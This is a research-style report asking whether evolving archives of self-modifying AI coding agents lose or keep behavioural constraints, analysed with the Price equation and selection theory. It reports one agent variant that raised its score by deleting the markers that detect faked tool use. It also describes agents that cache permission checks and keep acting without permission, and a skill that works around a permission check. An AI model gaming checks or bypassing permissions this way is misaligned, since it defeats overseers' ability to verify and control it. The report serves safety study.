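# Do archives of self-improving AI agents erode or preserve their agents' values?

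## How an archive of self-modifying agents works, and what counts as a value in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, calls tools such as a command line or a file editor, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a foundation model (a large model trained in advance for general use) and a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so an agent that can write software can rewrite its own scaffold. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems that improve themselves this way, often without changing the model.

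Some of these systems keep an archive, a stored collection of agent variants. The system picks a variant as a parent, has it produce an edited copy of itself, and scores the copy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The copy then joins the archive and may become a parent.

Most such benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes, but not whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack or asks before deleting somebody's files. One view is that such habits wear away over many rounds of selection, because nothing in the scoring rewards keeping them. Another is that they mostly survive, because they sit in parts of the agent that the search never edits or because they don't lower the agent's score. A laboratory that controls the scoring could also try to select for them directly. Which view is right depends a good deal on what the agents can edit, which variants the system keeps, and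 what enters the score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment, making each change and then testing how well the new version does on coding tasks.

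A run begins with a single agent, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple. It consisted of a frozen model, a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. A frozen model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change during the run. For the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in 2024. The run lasted 80 iterations, each of which produced one new variant.

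An iteration opens with the choice of a parent. The system draws parents at random, with odds that depend on two numbers:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks that variant $i$ solves, $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, and $p_i$ is the chance that the system draws it. The term $s_i$ climbs steeply for scores near 50%. The term $h_i$ shrinks as a variant accumulates children, which moves the search towards good variants that have had few chances. Nothing else enters the formula. (There is one exclusion: a variant with a perfect score cannot become a parent.)

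A small invented archive shows how the odds come out.

| Variant | Edited from | Score | Working children | Weight $s_i h_i$ | Chance of being drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (start) | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 8% |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 55% | 0 | 0.622 | 44% |

Variant 2 is about twice as likely as variant 1 to be the next parent, even though it solves fewer tasks. Variant 1 solves half the tasks, so $s = 1/(1+e^0) = 0.5$. It has three children, so $h = 1/4$ and its weight is $0.5 \times 1/4 = 0.125$. Variant 2 solves 40% of the tasks, so $s = 1/(1+e^1) = 0.269$. It has no children, so $h = 1$ and its weight is also 0.269.

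Each edit starts from the parent's failures. The main text of the paper describes each parent as analysing its own evaluation logs, but according to the appendix, a separate model read them, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhang and colleagues gave o1 the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, its patch and the official test results. They asked o1 to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a GitHub issue (the standard form in which programmers report a bug or request a feature). The parent then works on that issue as it would on any other programming job, except that it edits its own repository. One of the most productive edits in the main run replaced the whole-file overwrite with a command that swaps one passage for another and fails if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Other edits had the agent attempt a task several times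 and use a second model call to pick the best attempt.

Testing is expensive (about $350 for one variant on 60 tasks), so it happens in stages. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which check whether it can still edit code at all. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. A variant with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks, so a gap of a few points between two variants may be due only to luck. Luck therefore affects which variants reproduce.

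In the last step, any child that compiles and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the rest, which made up nearly half of all the children in the main run.

For any habit that the benchmark does not test, a few features of this procedure matter more than the others:

- Admission depends only on whether the variant runs and can edit code. A variant that has lost the habit of asking before it deletes files enters as easily as one that has kept it. (A variant so cautious that it declined to edit its own repository would presumably fail the working test, so caution of that particular kind does face selection.)
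- Every archived variant short of a perfect score keeps a non-zero chance of becoming a parent. Variant 0 in the table is the worst performer and has two children already, and it still comes up about once in ninety draws.
- The model is frozen, and the agents cannot edit the rule that picks parents or the rule that maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues left that to future work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, later made the procedure that proposes improvements editable too, while in their main experiments they kept parent selection and evaluation out of the agents' hands.

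In the 2025 results, the best variant solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects, against 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a smaller benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and successors have reported higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one at 78.3%, but on a 60-task subset and with a different model, so the figures aren't comparable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the human-filtered version of SWE-bench that all these systems use, published an audit that found faulty test cases and signs that the problems had appeared in models' training data. It said that SWE-bench no longer measured coding ability. The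 30-point gain is still evidence that the loop can raise the score it selects on, but it is harder to say how much better the agents became at programming.

### A branching tree or a single line

The simplest way to build a self-improving agent is to let it edit itself, keep the new version and repeat. Zhang and colleagues ran this as a control, but if an edit broke the agent's ability to edit code, they returned to the latest version that still worked. The control reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, barely above the starting agent. A poor edit became the base for every edit after it. They also tried a greedy version, which always branches from the best performer so far, and it reached 39.7%. They describe it as replicating the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which other researchers built at about the same time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that system as one agent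 that edits its own full Python codebase.

The full archive did better than either, seemingly because good variants often descend from mediocre ones. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child twice scored below its parent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that developed the system with a university laboratory, adds that some low-scoring ancestors introduced features that led to later breakthroughs, and that simple hill-climbing might have discarded them. The size of the gap is uncertain because runs are expensive and the SWE-bench comparison rests on very few of them, although three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results (a mean of 40.7% on the test subset, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points).

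*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) takes the same reasoning further. It pools the test results of a variant and all its descendants, and scores the variant by the fraction of those results that are passes. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, this pooled score had a correlation of 0.78 with the performance of the variant's best descendant, compared with 0.29 for the variant's own score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine uses.

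Keeping a tree of agents rather than a single line mostly affects whether a lost constraint can be recovered. Suppose an edit deletes the instruction to ask before removing files. In a single line, every later version also lacks the instruction unless another edit restores it. An archive still holds the parent with the instruction intact, and that parent may yet start another branch. But the archive also keeps the variant without the instruction, which will have many descendants if it scores well. The traits of a successful branch's founder matter more when agents are scored by their descendants, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because the whole branch's results then count in the founder's favour.

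### What counts as a value here

The agents here are Python repositories wrapped around a language model, so this report uses "value" in a narrow sense. A value is a constraint, meaning a disposition, visible in behaviour, to refrain from certain actions or to check before taking them. Examples are declining to write malware, asking before running a destructive command, and running the tests before reporting that they pass. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent wants anything, but it does require that somebody can put the variant in the relevant situation many times and count what it does.

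Let the share of such situations in which variant $i$ acts on a given constraint be $c_i$. Value drift is a change across generations in how common the constraint is (how many variants show it at all) or how strong it is (how high $c_i$ is in those that do). The change may be directional, if selection or the edits themselves favor one direction, or it may be a random walk. Value preservation means the constraint stays as common and as strong in descendants as it was in their ancestors. By this definition, drift can also be an improvement, such as an increase in how many variants ask before deleting things.

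Counting behaviour is well known to confuse what an agent is disposed to do with what it is able to do. A variant whose command-line tool no longer works will never delete a user's files, but not because it has preserved a value. The admission test removes the worst of these cases, since a child that can't edit code never enters the archive. It is harder to avoid mistaking greater ability for a weaker constraint. If better tools let a variant finish harmful tasks that its ancestor attempted and botched, it does more harm even though its constraints are as strong as before. A careful measurement therefore has to separate attempts from successes.

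### Where a constraint can sit

A search can erode only what it can change, directly or indirectly, so it matters a lot where a constraint is located. In this kind of agent, a constraint can be in roughly four places.

- The model's weights. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and with a frozen model no edit can remove that training. What an edit can do is change the text that the model reads before it decides. A new prompt or a workflow that splits a job into fragments might bring about behaviour that the original agent would not have shown, with the same weights throughout.
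- The prompt. "Ask before deleting anything" is one line of text. A variant can delete it, reword it, or surround it with so many other instructions that the model stops following it. The agent's memory, in systems that have one, is in the same position.
- Tool and workflow code. A file tool might reject paths outside the project folder, or a workflow might pause for approval. All of this is in the repository that the agent edits. The passage-swapping command above is a mild case of the search adding a check of this sort, because the check made for better editing.
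- A wrapper outside the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent inside an isolated sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access. No variant could edit those limits, so they could not drift.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws much the same boundary formally. It treats agent code and archived variants as mutable state, and model calls and evaluation feedback as part of a fixed specification of outside resources. The boundary holds only if the implementation enforces it. In a side experiment, one variant got a perfect score by deleting the markers that Zhang and colleagues used to detect faked tool use. It could do this because the code that wrote those markers was in the editable part.

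The search cannot change constraints in a wrapper, but the variants do not inherit them. The discovered scaffolds still worked when a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaced the original one. With the newer model, the best variant solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Moving such a scaffold to a new setting carries over whatever its prompts and tools contain, but not the sandbox.

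We can learn little from the original run about how editable constraints fare, because the starting agent had hardly any. Its prompt, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, gave the location of the repository, the problem to solve and the testing framework. The nearest thing to a constraint was an instruction, in the description of the command-line tool, to avoid commands with very large output. Any other restraints on the early variants came from Anthropic's training and from the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of writing explicit principles into the agent from the start. They note that the difficulty would be giving the system a reason to keep them, and suggest as one option a part of the system that cannot be modified and that can halt the rest. They also name retraining the model itself as a future direction. The search could then alter the weights too, which would remove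 the protection that a frozen model gives.

### The archive, the current parents and the deployed variant

The question of whether an archive's values have drifted has at least three answers at any given moment, depending on which variants one asks about. The first is the average over all $N$ variants in the archive, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$. The second weights each variant by its current chance of being drawn as a parent, $\sum_i p_i c_i$. The third is the $c_i$ of the one variant that people finally deploy.

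Suppose that variant 0 in the table above always asks before deleting files, and that the edit that produced variant 1 happened to remove the instruction to ask. Variants 3, 4 and 5 descend from variant 1, so they lack the instruction too. Variant 2 comes from a different edit and still has it. Two of the six variants in the archive (33%) therefore ask first. Among the parents, weighted by the odds in the last column, the share is 20%. The top scorer, variant 5, never asks.

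These numbers also change at different speeds. The archive's average changes slowly because variants are added but never removed. By the end of a run like the main one, the archive holds about forty variants, so one more shifts the average by two or three percentage points at most. The average can never reach zero if the starting agent had the constraint, because that agent stays in the archive. The parents' average can change faster, because one high-scoring child with no children of its own can immediately take a large share of the draws. The deployed agent's behavior can reverse with a single addition. If variant 2 in the example had a child that scored 60% and still asked first, the deployed agent would go from never asking to always asking, while the archive's average would rise from 33% to 43%.

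Which figure matters depends on the concern. Users of the finished product are exposed to only one variant, so only the figure for that variant matters to them. Anyone who plans to continue the search, or to start new runs from its results, should care about the parents, since the next generation comes from them. The archive as a whole matters mainly as a reserve of earlier variants. Zhang and colleagues record every edit, so if a constraint disappears, researchers can find the edit that removed it and restart from the variant just before.

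Developers choose which agent to deploy separately from the search, and they can use a different criterion. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy any of their agents in real development environments; they reported the top scorer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine returns the variant with the best estimated success rate, adjusted for how many tests it has had. Both choices are based only on task performance. A developer with the six variants in the table could instead deploy the highest-scoring one that still asks before deleting files. This is variant 2, which scores 15 points below the top scorer on the benchmark.

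## How selecting for one trait changes another

An agent's habit of asking before it deletes files can affect how many tasks it solves, even if the benchmark doesn't test for that habit. An agent that stops to ask may run out of time, or it may avoid deleting something it needs later. Either outcome changes its score and therefore its chance of being selected as a parent for new agents. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem for decades, since selection on an animal's body size can also change the length of its tail. Their mathematics applies to agents with few changes.

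### The Price equation

Suppose that eight of ten variants ask before deleting files and two have lost the habit. Each variant leaves offspring in proportion to its benchmark score, and the offspring then replace their parents. Imperfect editing makes 2% of the askers' offspring lose the habit (the transmission loss), and no edit restores it. Asking also lowers the score, so askers solve 40% of the tasks while the other two variants solve 50%.

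The askers contribute 8 × 0.40 = 3.2 units of offspring and the others 2 × 0.50 = 1.0, so 1.0/4.2 = 23.8% of the offspring have a parent without the habit. Askers produce the remaining 76.2%, and 2% of those lose the habit through editing, which adds 1.5 percentage points. The share without the habit rises from 20% to 25.3% in one generation.

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a general way to separate these two contributions. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, presented it as a treatment of "selection in general", with genetics as one application. Outside genetics, Price gave the example of students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ. The equation is

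$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The change in a trait's average is the sum of two terms. The first is the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by mean success. The second is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's success. In the example, $z_i$ is 1 for a variant without the habit and 0 for an asker, so the average $\bar z$ is the share of variants without the habit. Success $w_i$ is the variant's score. $\Delta z_i$ is the average difference in $z$ between variant $i$'s offspring and variant $i$, which is 0.02 for askers and zero for the others.

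The offspring's average trait value is $\mathrm{E}(w(z+\Delta z))/\bar w$, because a parent with twice the success counts twice. Subtracting the parents' average, $\bar z$, and using $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{E}(wz) - \bar w \bar z$ gives Price's equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission".

With the numbers above, mean success is 0.42 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.016. Selection therefore adds 0.016/0.42, or 3.8 percentage points, and transmission adds the other 1.5. The same calculation works if asking makes no difference to the score, or if it helps:

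| Effect of asking | Askers' score | Others' score | Selection (points) | Transmission (points) | Share without the habit after one generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs score | 0.40 | 0.50 | +3.8 | +1.5 | 25.3% |
| Makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +1.6 | 21.6% |
| Helps | 0.50 | 0.40 | −3.3 | +1.7 | 18.3% |

The benchmark doesn't measure the habit of asking in any row, but selection still acts on it in two of them, so selection can affect a constraint that isn't measured. The sign of the covariance determines whether selection makes the constraint rarer or more common, and the covariance depends on how asking affects the score. Transmission loss erodes the habit somewhat in every row, even when the habit is useful.

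Selection also requires variation. Gardner writes the selection term as the slope of success on the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. If all ten variants ask, the variance is zero, and selection can neither remove the habit nor protect it until an edit produces a variant that doesn't ask. The same is true of a refusal that comes from the frozen model's training and appears equally in every variant.

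Some biologists call Price's equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing on its own but defends it as a general definition of selection. For an archive, it is probably most useful for bookkeeping. With a record of each variant's ancestry and behavior, anyone can split an observed change exactly into a part due to selection and a part due to editing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation this way to track traits that a language model picks up in training even though the reward does not target them.

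### Where the losses settle

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the Price equation does not contain enough information to follow repeated rounds of selection. Looking several generations ahead therefore requires further assumptions, the simplest being that the scores and the 2% loss never change.

Let $q$ be the share of variants without the habit, $u$ the transmission loss, and $r$ the relative success of variants without the habit (their score divided by the askers' score). The share in the next generation is

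$$q' = \frac{rq + u(1-q)}{rq + (1-q)}$$

The share stops changing when $q' = q$. Multiplying out gives $(1-q)\,[\,q(1-r) - u\,] = 0$, which has two solutions. At $q = 1$ the habit is gone. The other solution is the resting share

$$q^* = \frac{u}{1-r}$$

which is below 1 only if $r < 1-u$. When asking helps, $r$ is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so the share without the habit settles at 0.02/0.2 = 10%. When asking costs score or makes no difference, $r$ is at least 1 and the habit eventually disappears, though at very different speeds:

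| Generation | Asking costs score | Makes no difference | Helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 25.3% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 98% | 47% | 10% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The decline stops at 10% because selection removes fewer variants without the habit as they become rarer. At 20%, selection removes 3.3 percentage points per generation and editing adds back 1.7, but at 10% the two amounts are equal. In a classic result from population genetics, a harmful mutation that arises at rate $\mu$ and lowers success by a fraction $s$ settles at a frequency of $\mu/s$. The same formula applies here, with $u$ as $\mu$ and $1-r$ as $s$. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) traces the result to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane.

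The condition $r < 1-u$ means that a habit can improve scores and still die out. If askers solve 50% of the tasks and the others 49.5%, $r$ is 0.99, and the habit of asking dies out because editing destroys it faster than selection can restore it. Frank discusses the equivalent case in genetics, in which transmission outweighs selection at every frequency and no inherited information builds up. With scores of 50% and 48%, the habit survives, but half of the variants lack it. Selection therefore keeps a constraint common only if the constraint helps by a clear margin relative to how often edits break it.

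The chance that a variant loses the trait in each generation depends partly on how many times it edits itself between tests. Frank notes that several rounds of mutation can occur for each round of selection, as seems to happen in the male germline of species that make large numbers of sperm. If each variant edited itself five times between tests, with a 2% chance of losing the trait each time, the loss per generation would be 9.6%, and the share of variants without the trait would settle at 48% instead of 10%.

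Steady losses of a helpful habit can also lower the average score, even though every generation is selected on that score. Suppose that asking helps, and that all the variants ask at the start and score 0.50 on average. Once the share without the habit has settled at 10%, the average is 0.49. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves more generally that average success is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

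The 2% figure and the assumption that no edit restores the habit are both invented. If 0.5% of the offspring of non-askers regained the habit, and it made no difference to the score, it would not disappear. The share without it would settle at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 80%. For one trait of real agents, the ability to edit code, the transmission loss can be calculated from a figure in the appendix of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). About 49% of the children in the SWE-bench run lacked this ability, though all their parents had it. Since the system discards those children, $r$ is zero, and the formula gives a settled share without the ability equal to the transmission loss. But almost any bug can break an agent's ability to edit code, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an edit would remove a line such as "ask before deleting". A later section covers experiments that measure the loss of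 constraints directly.

### Traits that move together

In the example, asking affects the score directly. A trait that has no effect on success can also become more or less common if it tends to occur together with one that does. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to tell direct from indirect selection when several traits vary at once. Their method is a regression of success on all the measured traits together. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the direct effect of trait $j$ with the other traits held constant, and the total selection on trait $i$ is

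$$s_i = \sum_j \beta_j P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the covariance between traits $i$ and $j$.

*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) works through one of their examples, a set of 94 bugs found on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them still alive. With traits measured in standard deviations, a larger thorax directly raised a bug's success (+0.58), and larger wings lowered it (−0.74). But bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings (correlation 0.71), so the wings contributed −0.74 × 0.71 = −0.53 to the selection on thorax size. Two other body parts took off a further 0.12. The total was slightly negative (−0.06), so the survivors had, if anything, smaller thoraxes, even though a large thorax helped.

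Something similar could happen to an agent that asks before deleting files. Asking might help on its own, but prompts that contain the instruction to ask might also contain long passages of general caution that use up the agent's time. Selection would then favor variants with shorter prompts, and the useful instruction could disappear along with those passages.

In other cases, a trait changes even though it seems to have no direct effect on survival. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a textbook supplement, describes a 1977 drought that killed most finches of one species on a Galápagos island. The finches ate the small seeds first, so birds that could crack large seeds survived better. Selection favored heavy birds and deep beaks. Beak length also increased, although a regression found no evidence that length itself affected survival.

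A correlated response lasts only if offspring inherit the traits. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes separating selection from inheritance as a lasting contribution of Lande and Arnold's work. Selection can act on a trait with no heritable basis, but the next generation will not differ as a result. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a variant might by chance skip asking during its test and score higher because of it. Its children would ask as often as before, because nothing in the code or prompts had changed.

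Traits that end up together by accident are also harder to separate in an archive than in finches. Sexual reproduction gradually separates them by reshuffling genes, but a child in the Darwin Gödel Machine copies one parent's whole repository. If the variant that invents a better file editor happens to have lost the habit of asking, all its descendants start with the better editor and without the habit, and only a later edit can change that. This is a correlated response in which neither trait affects the other.

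The link between two traits need not work the same way in both directions. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports on computer programs that reproduce, evolve and can perform simple logic functions. In one set of runs, rewarding a function called EQU also made the programs perform another function, OR, more often. Rewarding OR, however, eliminated EQU, even when the experimenters did not penalize EQU.

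*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlated response in language-model agents. Each run had twenty agents that used the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before each task). The agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. An agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

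Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although payments did not depend on accuracy. The model gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The evolved prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, with fines for wrong answers and no charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

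Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, in which they removed and copied agents at random. Success then covaries with other traits only by chance, which isolates the transmission term of the Price equation. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends, if anything, to make the agent more careful. Selection for low cost probably had to overcome that tendency. The experiment is good evidence that selecting for one trait can ruin another. It is weaker evidence about constraints, because accuracy is an ability rather than a constraint and the researchers chose two traits they already knew were linked.

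### Chance in a small population

The percentages in the ten-variant example are averages over many possible outcomes, and a single run with ten offspring can differ widely from them by chance. Suppose asking has no effect on the score, so each offspring has a 21.6% chance of lacking the habit. The number of offspring without it then has a standard deviation of 1.3, or 13 percentage points, about eight times the expected change of 1.6 points. The chance that all ten offspring ask is 9%, and the chance that four or more do not ask is 15%.

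Biologists call such chance changes random drift. Even without any transmission loss, drift would eventually leave a population of ten with either every member having the habit or none having it. Since drift doesn't change the average share that has the habit, the probability that the habit dies out equals the share that lacked it at the start, 20%.

Directional change has an expected sign, so it adds up over generations and recurs when somebody repeats the run. Random drift goes one way in one run and the other way in the next, and its average over many runs is zero. It is hard to tell the two apart in one small generation:

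- If asking costs score, there is still a 52% chance that no more than two of the ten offspring lack the habit, in which case an observer sees no erosion at all.
- If asking helps, there is a 27% chance that three or more lack it, and the habit appears to be eroding when the expected change is in its favor.

Two archives that end up with different habits are therefore weak evidence that selection caused the difference. Holsinger gives the same warning about isolated animal populations, which diverge by drift alone. In the neutral condition of the market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, yet only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived to the final round on average. Selection narrows the population further. With a price on tokens, an average of 1.3 lineages survived, and in eight out of ten runs every final agent descended from one founder. Any habit that founder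 had lost, for whatever reason, would have been missing from the whole population unless a later rewrite restored it.

Edits can be random in a similar sense. Frank distinguishes biased changes in transmission, which move a trait's average, from unbiased ones, which only spread the values out. An edit that is equally likely to make a variant ask a little more or a little less often is unbiased. But if a variant already asks every time, an edit can only make it ask less often. Editing therefore tends to weaken constraints that start out near-perfect, even if the edits are haphazard.

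### How a real archive differs from the example

In the example, each generation replaces its parents, but a real archive keeps its ancestors, so it changes more slowly than its new offspring do. Suppose asking lowers an agent's score and the system adds ten offspring at a time without discarding anything. After five batches, 28% of the archive and 33% of the newest batch lack the habit of asking, compared with 50% when offspring replace their parents. If asking helps, the share without the habit still settles at 10%, because at that level new offspring have the same make-up as the archive. The archive takes longer to get there because each batch is a smaller part of the whole.

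The Darwin Gödel Machine weights parents by the S-shaped curve given earlier, adjusted for the number of working children, rather than in proportion to score. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also based the odds on score and the number of working children. For variants with equally many children, the curve gives a 50% scorer 1.86 times the weight of a 40% scorer, where proportional weights would give 1.25 times. If asking lowers a variant's score by those ten points, the share without the habit rises from 20% to 33% in one generation, compared with 25.3% under proportional weights.

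The curve flattens at high scores, which weakens selection. A variant that scores 90% has only 1.03 times the weight of one that scores 80%. If asking raises the score from 80% to 90%, which is a large benefit, $r$ is 0.97. With a 2% transmission loss, the resting share of variants without the habit is then 67%, compared with 18% under proportional weights. The adjustment for children weakens selection further, because successful variants usually have more children.

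The Price equation still holds for such an archive if $w$ is each variant's chance of becoming a parent, not its score. In the previous section's six-variant archive, the share of variants that never asked was 13 percentage points higher when variants were weighted by that chance than when all variants counted equally. That gap is the selection term for the next draw.

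## The case that selecting on performance erodes unmeasured constraints

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties people want in an agent, such as safety and robustness, the self-improvement loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They found no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents, but this is only mildly reassuring because the starting agent had hardly any editable constraints to lose.

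A benchmark measures the effects of only a few of an agent's many habits. Any edit to the agent can disturb any habit, but selection removes the disturbance only if it lowers the score. Over many rounds, the argument goes, habits that don't help the score erode, and those that lower it disappear first. This can happen without any agent or developer intending it.

### Four routes to a lost constraint

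Selection erodes a constraint most directly when the constraint lowers the agent's score. During a SWE-bench test, the agent gets a single prompt and then works alone. If it stops to ask whether it may delete an old configuration file, nobody replies, and if it waits for an answer, it fails the task. Extra checks also use up time, which matters under a strict time limit. Other constraints don't affect the score on this benchmark. The tasks are ordinary bug reports, so a variant that would refuse to write malware is never asked to write any.

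How fast a constraint disappears depends a lot on how much it lowers performance. Suppose that variants that ask solve 29 of 60 tasks and variants that don't ask solve 30. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, a variant that doesn't ask is then 1.09 times as likely to become a parent, other things being equal. Suppose also that 1% of variants don't ask at the start, offspring replace their parents, and edits never remove or restore the habit of asking. Half the variants then lack the habit after about 53 generations. If variants that ask instead score ten percentage points lower than those that don't, this takes about seven generations.

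Safety checks are more at risk when the score includes running costs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks permission before every protected action. An edit makes the agent cheaper to run by storing the answer and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The new agent passes every test. Later, the service starts letting people delegate permissions to each other. Someone can now withdraw a permission further up the chain of delegation without changing that version number, and the agent keeps acting without permission. However, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues fully tested each new version before it ran, the final programs were correct and still cut service costs by over 43% on average.

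A constraint can also disappear by accident and not return. An edit might condense a long prompt and drop the line about asking before deleting files. If the score stays the same, selection won't favor agents that kept the line. Later edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine are unlikely to restore it, because they start from the parent's failed tasks, and those won't reveal a missing safeguard that never causes a failure. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports no natural recovery of lost safety, although its agents learn from stored experience and do not evolve in an archive.

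Gaming the measure is a third route. This happened in an archive in the side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with the variant that deleted the markers for detecting faked tool use. Its instructions had told it to leave the markers alone, so it raised its score by breaking a constraint. It reached the highest possible score, 2.0, after two edits in its lineage, while the best variant that didn't cheat reached 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they saw more of this kind of cheating when the functions were visible.

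The last route is inheritance. In the main coding run, many later improvements built on variant 24, which introduced the passage-swapping command. If that edit had removed a safeguard, all of them would have lacked it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. The agent stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high task score, and reuses the skill in later work. A model trained on records of that work may then learn the same shortcut.

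But Variant 24's descendants would also have inherited any safeguard that it kept, so inheritance alone is a reason to expect large changes in either direction. To predict erosion in particular, the argument also needs either selection against the constraint, because it lowers scores or hinders gaming, or edits that remove the constraint more often than they restore it. These two conditions correspond to the two terms of the Price equation.

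### Does safety cost performance?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the claim in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They argue that selection rewards capability over safety whenever the score leaves safety out, and that this is a property of optimization itself. In their words, "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". As evidence for the first half of that statement, they cite the "safety tax", the finding that safety training reduces task performance.

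The name comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They took s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal give a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. They measured accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

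| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training therefore lowered accuracy by 31 points with one dataset and by 7 with the other. The second row is also relevant to the erosion argument because training for reasoning alone had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

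It's less clear that the model had to lose accuracy to become safer. DirectRefusal left it less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason, perhaps because 1,000 examples of very short reasoning trained it to reason less. Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models on the science questions alone. With one, LIMO32B, SafeChain cut accuracy by 8 points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. With the other, a DeepSeek model, SafeChain cut accuracy by only 1 point and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. At least some of the lost accuracy seems to come from the particular training data.

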